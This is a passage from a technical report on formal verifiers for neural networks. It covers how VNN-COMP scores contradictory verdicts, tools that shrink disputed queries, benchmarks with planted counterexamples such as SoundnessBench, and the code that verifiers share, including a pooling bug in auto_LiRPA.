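With the tolerance, 433 "holds" verdicts went from earning 10 points each to losing 150, because another tool's counterexample now counted against them. This raised the total number of wrong results from 62 to 495. For every tool, the increase in wrong results equals the decrease in accepted "holds" verdicts.

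All seven tools have the same number of accepted "violated" verdicts in both sets of results, although a strict check should also have lowered that number for tools whose counterexamples fail it. Without the tolerance, the scoring must therefore have given points to both sides of some contradictions.

The verdict counts on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 200 queries, confirm this. Without the tolerance, α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 "violated" verdicts and NNV for 190 "holds" verdicts. These total 219, so both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 queries. When the organisers applied the tolerance, NNV lost credit for exactly 19 verdicts and fell from first place on this benchmark, with 1,900 points, to last, with −1,140.

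The largest change came from safeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN answered all of them, with 433 "holds" verdicts and 647 violations. Without the tolerance, SobolBox had 795 accepted "holds" verdicts, so at least 362 of them contradicted α,β-CROWN. Most of the contradicting verdicts were probably wrong, because SobolBox's "holds" verdicts are only estimates and four other tools each reported more than 630 violations.

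All 50 *SoundnessBench* queries have counterexamples, so the right answer to each is "violated". Without the tolerance, CORA got credit for 18 "holds" verdicts and NeuralSAT for 12, while α,β-CROWN got credit for 50 "violated" verdicts. The tolerance correctly turned all 30 "holds" verdicts into errors. The remaining 21 changes came from NNV on CIFAR-100 and from PyRAT on a benchmark of indoor camera images. The organisers had no independent record of the right answers for those, so not all 433 changes are proven false "holds" verdicts.

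Wu pointed out that the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place in the overall ranking, putting nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, ahead of NNV. The eightfold increase in wrong results was barely visible in the ranking.

### What the 2026 rules decided

Allowing a tolerance can make a correct proof look wrong because it changes the question. Suppose the input region ends at x = 2, and a network's output is acceptable for every x up to 2 but first becomes unacceptable at x = 2.0000005. The condition holds throughout the region, but a checker that lets inputs miss the region by up to 10⁻⁶ would accept x = 2.0000005 as a counterexample and penalise a verifier that had correctly proved the condition. Ladner and colleagues' reason for changing the rules is that two contradictory answers could both be right, one for the original query and the other for the relaxed one.

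Since 2026, the reported input has had to lie in the region exactly. The organisers replay it with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and its supporting software, always on a CPU, and compare the output with the original condition. There are three possible results:

- If the output breaks the condition exactly, the tool earns 10 points, and the counterexample refutes any "holds" verdict on that query.
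- If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns 10 points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools.
- If the output misses by more than that, or the input lies outside the region, the result is wrong and costs 150 points.

The tolerance for outputs is a hundred times wider than in 2025, but it has much less effect because it only protects the tool that reported the counterexample. The rule also explicitly allows two tools to earn full points for opposite verdicts. This is sensible for a contest, since neither developer deserves a penalty for a rounding difference. But for an engineer, a disagreement within the tolerance leaves the query unsettled, and the points table doesn't show it.

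Fixing the software and the processor type makes the result reproducible but not uniquely correct. The reference run also rounds its numbers, whereas many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Ladner and colleagues therefore call the rule a compromise and say that it can't define validity for borderline cases independently of the implementation. For a particular product, the hardware and software on which the network will run are a better reference, because a counterexample that works there is a real failure of the product even if another computer calculates a different result.

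### Why not take a vote?

With three or more verifiers, a user could accept the majority verdict. SV-COMP, the competition for ordinary software verifiers, uses voting in a related way. Along with its verdict, a verifier submits a witness, a file that describes, for example, a run of the program that ends in a failure. Separate programs called validators try to confirm the witness, and the competition can put its status to a vote among them. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) lists standards for comparing tools, including common formats for their results, among the competition's aims. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) covers the latest round.

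Voting makes more sense for ordinary programs than for neural networks. When a program's witness describes a failing run only partly, validators have to search for the missing details and can disagree. A neural network's counterexample specifies the whole input, so one run of the network is enough to test it.

A vote can also overrule a valid counterexample, which is better evidence than a majority. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, five tools returned "holds" on one ACAS Xu query and none returned "violated". If a sixth tool had produced a valid counterexample, it would have been outvoted five to one, although a single replay would have proved it right.

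When there is no valid counterexample, a majority vote is still weak evidence, because the tools' errors aren't independent. In the earlier worked example, each tool errs on half of the hard queries. A majority of three such tools is wrong on half of them too, so the vote is no better than a single tool on these queries. If more than half of all tools erred on some type of query, the vote would be worse than a single tool, and adding voters would make it even worse.

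The 2025 results show how a majority vote could pick the wrong answer. If NeuralSAT's 12 false "holds" verdicts on *SoundnessBench* fell on the same queries as CORA's false verdicts, a vote among those two tools and α,β-CROWN would have been wrong by two to one each time. Tools that time out on a hard query don't vote, which can leave the decision to tools that returned an unsound verdict.

A person can also investigate the dispute. In the 2025 round of CHC-COMP, a competition for solvers of constrained Horn clauses (a type of logical formula), solvers disagreed on some benchmarks. Martin Blicha then examined the cases and proposed corrected answers with written justifications, which the organisers asked all stakeholders to review. This is slow, but unlike counting verdicts, it produces reasons that others can check.

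### Shrinking a disputed query

A disputed query may involve thousands of neurons, far too many to work through by hand. DelBugV, a tool that Elsaleh and Katz built, uses a technique called delta debugging to make the query smaller while preserving the disagreement. It simplifies the network a little, runs both verifiers again, and keeps the change if they still contradict each other or if the suspect verifier still reports an invalid counterexample. If the disagreement disappears or a verifier times out, DelBugV undoes the change and tries another. It does not simplify the condition, because conditions are usually simple already.

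The most effective simplification removes ReLUs. DelBugV runs the network on the reported counterexample and records which ReLUs pass their input through and which return zero. It then replaces each ReLU in a layer with the identity function or zero, accordingly. This makes the layer linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next one.

In the fragile toy network, suppose the reported counterexample is x = 0.8. The first neuron receives −0.8 and returns 0, while the second receives 5.6 and returns it unchanged. The replacement removes the hidden layer, so A's score is always 5 and B's score is 2x + 4. At x = 0.8, the scores are still 5 and 5.6. If the faulty verifier still returns "holds", its handling of ReLUs is probably not the cause, since none are left. The engineer can instead check how the verifier reads the file or interprets the condition.

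DelBugV can also merge two neurons in the same layer. If both are active on the counterexample, the new neuron gets the average of their incoming weights, and DelBugV chooses its outgoing weights to keep the next layer's inputs the same. If only one is active, DelBugV deletes the other. A third method converts convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, into ordinary ones so that they can be merged too.

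The order of the attempts affects how long the process takes, because each attempt means running the verifiers again. In a test on five disputes, 37.2% of merges preserved the disagreement when DelBugV picked pairs of neurons arbitrarily. This rose to 75.9% when it started with inactive neurons and paired those with similar values. The final networks were almost the same size either way.

Elsaleh and Katz applied the full procedure to 13 disputes from the 2021 competition, which involved the verifiers Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl. DelBugV removed 96.8% of the neurons on average. Eleven of the disputes concerned ACAS Xu networks, which shrank from 310 neurons to between 6 and 13. The largest network shrank from 9,326 neurons to 12. In one case the reduced network kept all eight of its layers, which suggests that this disagreement depended on the ReLUs between them.

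After some simplification, the faulty tool might give the right answer and the reference tool the wrong one, which Elsaleh and Katz call a "flip". The two tools would still disagree, so DelBugV would continue simplifying, but it would now be preserving a bug in the reference tool. Elsaleh and Katz think this is unlikely because each step changes the network only slightly, and they suggest using several reference tools that must all agree. That reduces the risk, but it again relies on the reference tools not sharing an error.

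A small enough query offers a better safeguard, since the engineer can solve it without any of the disputed tools. One of the 13 networks shrank from 1,306 neurons to 11, leaving only an input layer and an output layer, with no ReLUs. A network like this has a counterexample exactly when a short list of linear inequalities has a solution, which a general-purpose solver can determine and a person can check. The answer shows which verifier is wrong on the reduced query. It doesn't settle the original query, because the two networks are different functions, but it can lead the developer to the bug. Once the developer has fixed it, the verifier can be run on the original query again.

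### When the dispute stays open

Some disputes remain unresolved after all of this because the counterexample fails on replay, or works on only one machine, and nobody finds the bug. The outcome then depends on which verdict applies by default.

In VNN-COMP, the "holds" verdict stands unless a counterexample refutes it. It is fair to ask for evidence from the tool that reports a violation, since that tool can supply it most easily. The organisers would also like evidence for "holds" verdicts, and their long-term goal is proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an incorrect "holds" verdict earns the same 10 points as a correct one if nobody finds a counterexample.

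In a safety argument, if one tool returns "holds" and another returns "violated" with an input that fails the check, the engineer should record the query as "unknown" rather than count the failed check as support for the proof. The engineer wants to claim that no counterexample exists, and so bears the burden of proof. This leaves one more query to investigate or to exclude from the claim.

The competition's penalties don't carry over to safety claims either. A false "holds" and an unusable counterexample each lose a tool 150 points, and the published totals combine them. But a false "holds" can hide a dangerous input, whereas an unusable counterexample mostly wastes an engineer's time. A tool can also gain points overall with one error in every twenty answers, which would be far too many for a safety claim.

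If the verifiers disagree because of rounding, the engineer can run both on a stricter query that requires the correct class to beat every other class by a small margin, chosen to be larger than the rounding differences between machines. If both return "holds", the near-ties that caused the dispute no longer matter. If either finds a valid counterexample, the network may still satisfy the original query in exact arithmetic, but the scores are too close for the engineer to rely on that result.

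## Which wrong verdicts has cross-checking caught, and which has it missed?

Every VNN-COMP round is a large cross-check, since the organisers run the tools on the same queries and compare the answers. A "holds" verdict stands unless some tool refutes it, so the competition's record shows only the errors that this comparison exposed. Finding the errors it missed requires queries whose answers are known in some other way.

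### What the competition has caught

Comparison exposed errors as early as the 2021 round, which supplied the 13 disputes that Elsaleh and Katz later reduced in size. Errors are still common. Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 wrong results on the regular track in 2026, from eight of the thirteen tools.

| Tool | Wrong results | Accepted answers | Wrong share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 79% |
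| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 0.03% |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v had no recorded wrong results, which means only that nobody refuted their "holds" verdicts and that their counterexamples passed the check. Vibecheck, which came second overall with 3,108 accepted answers, is a new tool from Stony Brook University. Its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

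These totals mix false "holds" verdicts with unusable counterexamples, but the results for single benchmarks sometimes distinguish the two. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, three tools each settled all 186 queries, finding 139 that hold and 47 that are violated. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, got 46 of the violated queries right and had three wrong results. At most one of the three can be on the remaining violated query, so at least two were claimed violations of conditions that hold. nnenum got credit for all 139 "holds" verdicts, so its one wrong result on this benchmark was on a violated query, where it either returned a false "holds" or reported an unusable counterexample.

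Only Agate's description gives a cause for any of the errors: the counterexample bug mentioned earlier. Agate's error counts fit this explanation on several benchmarks. On one that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, other tools found 17 violations and Agate had 17 wrong results. But the bug can't explain all of Agate's errors. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 queries, so at most 13 can have counterexamples. Agate had 18 wrong results there, so at least five were on queries that hold.

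NeuralSAT's 94 errors are harder to interpret. In 2025 it had 5, or 17 with the tolerance, and both competition reports link to the same version of its code. If the links are right, the count rose because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and the checking rules changed, not because the tool got worse. An error count depends on the queries as well as the tool, so a low count on one set of queries is weak evidence that the tool will make few errors on another.

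SobolBox's results on the image-generating networks show how an error can go unrecorded. SobolBox had two wrong results there, but it also got credit for nine "holds" verdicts, which are only estimates. α,β-CROWN got credit for only eight, so at least one of SobolBox's nine has no matching proof from α,β-CROWN. That verdict still earned full points because no tool found a counterexample.

### Changing networks until the tools disagree

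Competition benchmarks are public, so developers can fix their tools' errors on them in advance. In *DeepGalaxy*, Xie and Zhang (2022) instead generated new queries automatically. They used differential testing, which means running several programs on the same input and checking whether their outputs differ.

Their program, DeepGalaxy, started from one query about a network that recognises handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The query asked whether the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within 0.1 of a given image. In each round the program picked an earlier query and changed it. It had five ways to change the network:

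- add random noise to the weights
- shuffle the weights coming into one neuron
- set a neuron's outgoing weights to zero
- flip the sign of a neuron's value before the activation function
- swap two neurons in a layer

Four more rules added to, subtracted from, removed or switched the constants in the condition. For example, a rule might change the distance from 0.1 to 0.15. DeepGalaxy then ran Marabou and two older verifiers, ERAN and Neurify, on the new query. A round took 39.6 seconds on average.

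Xie and Zhang report five bugs, two each in Marabou and ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of theirs and fixed one. The developers of Marabou and Neurify had not confirmed the other three, so these are suspected bugs.

DeepGalaxy's rule for recognising a bug is also too broad, because it reports one whenever a tool crashes or its result differs from the others'. A sound verifier may return "unknown" where another returns "holds", as interval arithmetic did on the robust toy network. Xie and Zhang describe ERAN's verification as incomplete, so ERAN can differ from Marabou without any bug. If two of the three tools returned "unknown", the rule would report a bug in the one tool that had settled the query. A disagreement shows that a tool is wrong only when one tool returns "holds" and another returns "violated". Xie and Zhang inspected the reported bugs by hand, which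 should have removed some false alarms, but they don't say how many of the five were crashes and how many were wrong verdicts.

The starting network also limits what this method can find. Its five changes to the network alter weights or neurons but never add a new type of layer. If DeepGalaxy starts from a fully connected network, it will therefore never test how a verifier handles pooling, a common operation in image networks. It also cannot detect an error that all three tools make.

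### The perfect score of 2023

In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "holds" on every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. No participant found a counterexample for any query, so no verdict contradicted Marabou's. *SoundnessBench* reports that the result was later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

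The benchmark's design made a contradiction very unlikely. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, wanted queries that were hard to prove. For each image, the team searched for a counterexample with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that starts from a random input in the region and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead. The team discarded an image if any of 1,000 such attempts found a counterexample, or if a simple method could prove the network robust on it. It kept 100 queries for each of two networks.

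This leaves hardly any queries on which a false "holds" could be refuted. The benchmark's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* now warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In its CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same team deliberately kept some queries with counterexamples, around 18%, to help identify unsound results.

A perfect score on the vision transformer benchmark was suspicious. In 2025 the best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 125 of the 200 queries, and PyRAT proved 83. When one tool proves far more than all the others, an engineer has reason to investigate even if no verdicts conflict.

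In a milder case from the 2025 results, NNV returned "holds" on 71 of 72 queries about an object detector, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN, 52 for NeuralSAT and 40 for PyRAT. At least ten of NNV's verdicts therefore had no matching proof from α,β-CROWN, and no tool reported a violation. Those verdicts may all be correct, but the comparison gives no evidence either way. Some may come from NNV's probabilistic mode.

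### Planting counterexamples where attacks don't find them

A better test needs queries whose counterexamples are hard for verifiers to find. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack such as PGD. If the attack succeeds, the tool returns "violated" without running the code that constructs proofs, so a bug in that code goes unnoticed.

*SoundnessBench* solves this by training networks around chosen counterexamples. The inputs are random numbers, and each is randomly assigned one of two labels. For each network, the researchers draw 20 inputs and surround each with a region of radius ε, either 0.2 or 0.5. Ten of the regions get a planted counterexample. Each of its coordinates differs from the original input's by 98% to 100% of ε, so it lies near a corner of the region. The other ten get none, so that developers can't assume every query is violated.

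Training then pursues two goals that conflict:

1. At each planted input, the network should choose the wrong class. The training aims for a lead of only 0.01, because a larger lead makes the input easier to find.
2. Everywhere else in the regions, the network should choose the right class. In each of 5,000 training rounds, PGD searches for inputs that fool the network, and training corrects the network on them.

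With ordinary adversarial training, the two goals conflict. Correcting the network on new inputs makes it fail again on earlier ones, and none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden in the researchers' tests. They therefore kept the inputs that PGD had found in the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them together. The small lead also mattered. Across four test settings, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with it, and at most 1.2 without it.

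All 260 planted inputs fooled their networks. The researchers then attacked every region more strongly than a verifier would, using PGD with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each and a collection of other attacks called AutoAttack. They kept only the queries where these attacks found no counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks of nine designs.

The hidden counterexamples lie in very small areas of misclassified inputs. In one network with 25 inputs and an ε of 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was about 0.00026 away on average. A cube extending that far in every direction fills roughly 10⁻⁸² of the region, so random sampling would practically never find it. But the distance is large compared with ordinary rounding errors in the inputs, and anyone who knows the planted input can run it again to confirm that a "holds" verdict is false.

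### Which verifiers returned false proofs

The researchers tested the 2024 competition versions of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a version of NeuralSAT, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. They included the older Marabou because the newer one didn't support vision transformers. Each tool had 100 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were each run both with activation splitting, which splits a query by the state of individual neurons, and with input splitting, which cuts the input region into smaller pieces.

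The table gives the number of false "holds" verdicts, with α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in activation-splitting mode.

| Networks | Queries with a hidden counterexample | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | not supported | 19 | not supported |
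| All others | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false verdicts are concentrated in a few kinds of network. No tool returned a false "holds" on the other 148 queries, which cover most of the fully connected and convolutional networks that verifiers usually handle. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this kind of clustering makes tools more likely to fail together than if their errors were independent.

### Two tools, one pooling bug

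α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, and *SoundnessBench* traces their false verdicts to how that library handled average-pooling layers. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. auto_LiRPA always treated the stride (the distance the window moves each time) as equal to the kernel size (the window's width), and it gave no warning when the two differed.

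This can produce a false proof. Suppose a row of six values is averaged with kernel size 3 and stride 2, so the windows cover values 1 to 3 and values 3 to 5. A verifier that assumes a stride of 3 puts the second window on values 4 to 6. Both strides give two averages, so nothing crashes. Suppose also that the first three values lie between 5 and 6, the last three between 0 and 1, and the condition is that the second average stays below 2. The verifier calculates that this average is at most 1 and returns "holds", but in the real network it can reach (6 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 2.7.

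The ten affected queries came from two settings, one with a single hidden counterexample and the other with nine. In activation-splitting mode, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned "holds" on all ten. PyRAT and Marabou proved none of them.

A cross-check also depends on whether those tools returned "violated" or merely gave no answer. PyRAT found no counterexample for any pooling network, so it gave no answer on all ten. For both versions of Marabou, the published figure is 25%, averaged over four pooling settings, one of which had no queries left. The other settings had 1, 9 and 10 queries, so the average is exactly 25% only if Marabou found every counterexample in one of them and none in the other two. It therefore contradicted one, nine or none of the ten false verdicts, depending on which setting that was.

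| Pair of tools | False "holds" confirmed | Contradicted | Neither confirmed nor contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN and PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT and PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN and Marabou | 0 | 0, 1 or 9 | 10, 9 or 1 |
| NeuralSAT and Marabou | 0 | 0, 1 or 9 | 10, 9 or 1 |
| PyRAT and Marabou | 0 | no false "holds" to contradict | no false "holds" to confirm |

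An engineer who paired α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would have had ten confirmed verdicts, all false. With PyRAT as the second tool, the engineer would have accepted all ten false verdicts by trusting any proof that PyRAT didn't contradict, but none of them by trusting only proofs that PyRAT confirmed.

Under the stricter rule, pairing α,β-CROWN with PyRAT would have protected the engineer here, but only by confirming nothing about the pooling networks. Neither PyRAT nor Marabou proved any of the 40 ordinary queries about these networks, where no counterexample is known, so neither would have confirmed a proof even if α,β-CROWN had no bug.

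On the 206 queries, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each made ten errors, and they shared all ten. If they had erred independently, the expected number of shared errors would be about 0.5 (10 × 10/206). The ratio of actual to expected shared errors, the measure calculated earlier, is therefore 20.6, the highest possible with these counts. But all ten errors come from one bug, so they amount to a single observation of a shared fault, and the ratio can't be used as an estimate for other networks.

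Switching to input splitting helped somewhat because the tools left some queries unanswered, but the bug was still there. α,β-CROWN returned seven false "holds" verdicts and NeuralSAT four, and both were wrong on between one and four queries. Changing the random seed didn't help. In a repeat test on a pooling network, α,β-CROWN with activation splitting returned false proofs on all the queries with each of five seeds.

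ACT includes a check that can expose this kind of bug without a second verifier. The check runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the network's internal values lie within the computed bounds, according to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce. In the six-value example, any input in the region would reveal the error, because the second average is never below 5/3 and the verifier's upper bound is 1. The check doesn't need a counterexample, so it would work even on a query that holds. However, it would miss some bugs, for example one that leaves all the bounds correct but makes the verifier skip one of the cases it has split the query into.

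The researchers sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the library, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

### Marabou's 29 uncontradicted proofs

The 2023 version of Marabou made more errors than the other tools, with ten false proofs on one network that uses tanh (a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation function) and 19 on the two vision transformers. No other tool shared these errors, so by the usual argument for dissimilar tools, a cross-check should have caught them easily.

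No other tool contradicted any of the old Marabou's false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT found no counterexample on any tanh or vision transformer network, and neither did PyRAT or the newer Marabou on the networks they supported. The other tools didn't confirm the false proofs either, but they also proved none of the 40 ordinary queries about these networks, whereas the old Marabou returned "holds" on 30.

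At least one tool returned a false "holds" on 39 of the 206 queries, and another tool contradicted it on at most nine of those. The number is low partly because the researchers kept only counterexamples that strong attacks had missed. On an ordinary query, a second tool's attack is much more likely to find a counterexample. The remaining danger is a rare failure that no tool's search can find. In that case, a cross-check can stop a false proof only if the second tool doesn't confirm it.

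Marabou's developers suspect that the false verdicts came from its link to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that Marabou uses for part of the calculation, but *SoundnessBench* reports that the exact cause is unknown. The 2023 competition result also pointed to an external solver, so the planted counterexamples probably exposed the same weakness, this time proving the verdicts false.

### Queries built from logic puzzles

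Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester obtained known answers a different way, by building his SAT ReLU benchmark from logical formulas. Each formula has between 2 and 100 variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, then turned each into a network with one hidden layer.

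Such a network can represent true as 1 and false as 0, with one neuron for each clause. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false (c is 1 and both a and b are 0) and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' values, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The verifier may also try values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula. To rule these out, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. The second output sums this expression over all variables. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. One exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

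In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 queries in this benchmark correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples and proved 9 of the other 50 queries. nnenum answered 44 queries and NNV answered 18, all correctly. The 33 wrong results from SobolBox mentioned earlier were also on this benchmark. They were probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs, because a tool that returned "holds" too readily should also have got credit for some of the 50 queries that do hold, and SobolBox got credit for none. For 2026, SobolBox's developer added a separate search for this type of problem, and that search never returns "holds".

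SAT ReLU therefore gives no clear example of a false "holds". But its networks contain only fully connected layers and ReLUs, so it tests only a small part of a verifier's code, and a perfect score on it does not guarantee correct verdicts on other benchmarks. In the 2025 results, all 30 false "holds" verdicts on the competition's edition of *SoundnessBench* came from CORA and NeuralSAT, which made no errors on SAT ReLU. NeuralSAT found 30 of the 50 planted counterexamples and left 8 queries unanswered, while CORA found none and left 32 unanswered.

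Cross-checking these two tools against each other could have confirmed up to 12 false verdicts. Adding α,β-CROWN would have contradicted every one, since it found all 50 counterexamples. This is the best result for cross-checking on planted queries. However, α,β-CROWN's own team had proposed the benchmark and announced that every query was violated, so the result is weak evidence of how often α,β-CROWN would find a rare failure in a new network.

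The 2026 edition has 60 queries and adds a second network. Its description says only that some of the queries contain hidden counterexamples. This removes an easy way to avoid penalties, because developers who know that every query is violated can set their tool never to return "holds" on the benchmark.

The competition has not yet made full use of known answers, but Ladner and colleagues list scoring verifiers against them as an idea for future rounds.

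### How sensitive the tests are

The evidence about missed errors comes from only a few bugs. One fault in auto_LiRPA and one or more unexplained faults in an old version of Marabou caused the false proofs on the 39 queries. The tests covered four verifiers in versions from 2023 and 2024, and the developers have since fixed the pooling bug. Current versions may do better, or they may contain new bugs in code for newer types of network.

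The networks in *SoundnessBench* are artificial, with at most 75 inputs and random labels. The researchers kept them small because a verifier's soundness can't be tested if it runs out of time. The benchmark would therefore miss bugs that appear only in very large networks. Developers might also add a stronger attack to their tools that finds the hidden counterexamples. The tools could then answer "violated" without running the code that constructs proofs, and the researchers would have to train new networks against that attack.

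The researchers also measured how large an error must be before the benchmark reveals it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input region and the bounds inside the network by a chosen percentage. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool.

Surprisingly, a verifier that made its region and all its bounds a quarter too narrow would have passed the test on all four networks. The planted counterexamples lie in the outermost 2% of the region, so shrinking the region by 3% already excludes them. But the damaged tools presumably still couldn't finish a proof within the time limit, so they returned no answer where a faster tool would have returned a false one.

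## What code, algorithms and developers do the verifiers share?

The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA produced the same false proofs in two verifiers because both used that library. Other verifiers could fail together in this way if they share components, but developers publish only part of the information needed to check. Ladner and colleagues reproduce each team's description of its tool, along with the licences it needs and usually the exact version of the code. Tool papers and repositories provide some of the missing details.

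### What each verifier is built from

The tables below cover seven verifiers. Marabou last appeared in the competition results in 2024, so its entries come from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024). The other six took part in the July 2026 competition. Some details about NeuralSAT come from two earlier papers, *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) and the later tool paper *NeuralSAT* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer.

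| Verifier | Version | Language | Code that computes bounds | Optimisation solver | Tensor library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2026 competition repository | Python | auto_LiRPA | Gurobi, for some benchmarks | PyTorch |
| NeuralSAT | commit 8c6a493, listed in 2025 and 2026 | Python | auto_LiRPA, with additions | Gurobi | PyTorch (as of 2023) |
| Marabou | commit 1a3ca60, 2024 | C++, with a Python interface | its own | its own; Gurobi optional | none named |
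| PyRAT | commit 2dc848d, 2026 | Python | its own, for zonotopes | none named | none named |
| NNV | commit 376568b, 2026 | MATLAB | its own, for star sets | none named | MATLAB |
| nnenum | commit fa2a14d, 2026 | Python | its own, for star sets and zonotopes | GLPK; Gurobi optional | none named |
| CORA | commit 798551a, 2026 | MATLAB | its own, for zonotopes | none named | MATLAB |

| Verifier | Network reader | Search for counterexamples | Developers |
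|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | a converter to PyTorch, not named | PGD | University of Illinois, with UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen |
| NeuralSAT | a converter to PyTorch, not named | random search, then PGD (as of 2023) | George Mason University and University of Virginia |
| Marabou | not named | part of its main search | Hebrew University, Stanford and NRI Secure |
| PyRAT | not named | not named | CEA List and OCamlPro |
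| NNV | not named | runs the network on a fixed number of samples | Vanderbilt University |
| nnenum | ONNX Runtime, at least for linear layers | not named | Stony Brook University |
| CORA | not named | repeatedly narrows down the set of unsafe inputs | Technical University of Munich |

"Not named" means the published description doesn't identify the component. The most serious gap is the network reader, which every tool needs to convert an ONNX file into its own representation. If two tools use the same converter and it misreads an operation, both will analyse the wrong network. An engineer who has to show that two tools are dissimilar, for example to an aviation authority, would need to ask the developers or read the code.

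The tables omit the query parser because Ladner and colleagues describe it the same way for every tool. Under VNN-LIB 1.0, each team had to write its own parser. If most teams adopt the ready-made parsers for version 2.0, tools will interpret queries more consistently, but a bug in a shared parser will affect every tool that uses it. In the 2026 round, tools used the 1.0 version of a query whenever the 2.0 version contained something they couldn't handle, so two tools may have answered the same query from different files.

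### Shared code, shared algorithms and shared ideas

Two verifiers can run the same code, implement the same published algorithm separately, or share only a mathematical idea. A mistake in analysing the fragile toy network shows the difference. In that network, B scores 6 and A scores 5 at x = 1. A's margin over B is h₁ + 1 − 2x for every x between −2 and 2.

A verifier that uses linear bound propagation encloses h₁ between two straight lines. The upper line is x + 2, and one possible lower line is 2x − 2. To bound the margin from below, the verifier must use the lower line, which gives a bound of −1 and correctly leaves the query unproved. If a programmer uses the upper line by mistake, the margin appears to be at least 3 − x, which never falls below 1 in the region, and the verifier returns a false "holds".

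If a library contains a mistake, every verifier that calls the faulty code gets the same wrong bound, even if the rest of each program is completely different.

If two teams write their own code from the same paper, a slip by one programmer affects only that team's tool. But both tools inherit any mistake in the paper, such as a formula with the two lines swapped or a proof that omits a case. Both teams might also misread the same unclear passage. They can also independently make the same slip in a step that is especially easy to get wrong, as several of Knight and Leveson's programmers did with angles.

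Tools that share only an idea have no formula in common. For example, nearly all verifiers enclose a neuron's possible values in a simple shape and split the query if the shape is too loose. A loose shape leads to "unknown", so this kind of sharing mostly makes tools fail to answer the same queries. It leads to shared false proofs only if the idea includes a false assumption, such as that the network computes with exact real numbers.

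Many published methods appear in several tools:

| Method | Tools |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds from CROWN or DeepPoly | through auto_LiRPA: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple; otherwise: Marabou, nnenum, Bright, Vibecheck |
| Star sets | NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck |
| Zonotopes | PyRAT, CORA, NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck |
| PGD attack | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, SuperSimple, n2v |

CROWN and DeepPoly were published separately, but auto_LiRPA's documentation treats them as one algorithm. An error in that algorithm's basic rule for ReLUs would affect seven tools, but it is unlikely to have survived so many implementations and years of competition. Rules for newer operations, such as those in transformers, have had fewer implementers and less testing, so an error in a paper that defines them is more plausible.

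The last row of the table matters because a second verifier contradicts a false "holds" only if it finds a counterexample. Two tools that both search with PGD tend to miss the same counterexamples, even if their proof methods are unrelated.

### auto_LiRPA in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN's developers wrote, represents a network as a graph of PyTorch operations and computes bounds for every node. SuperSimple adds little more to it than a PGD attack, so its proofs provide almost no independent check on α,β-CROWN's.

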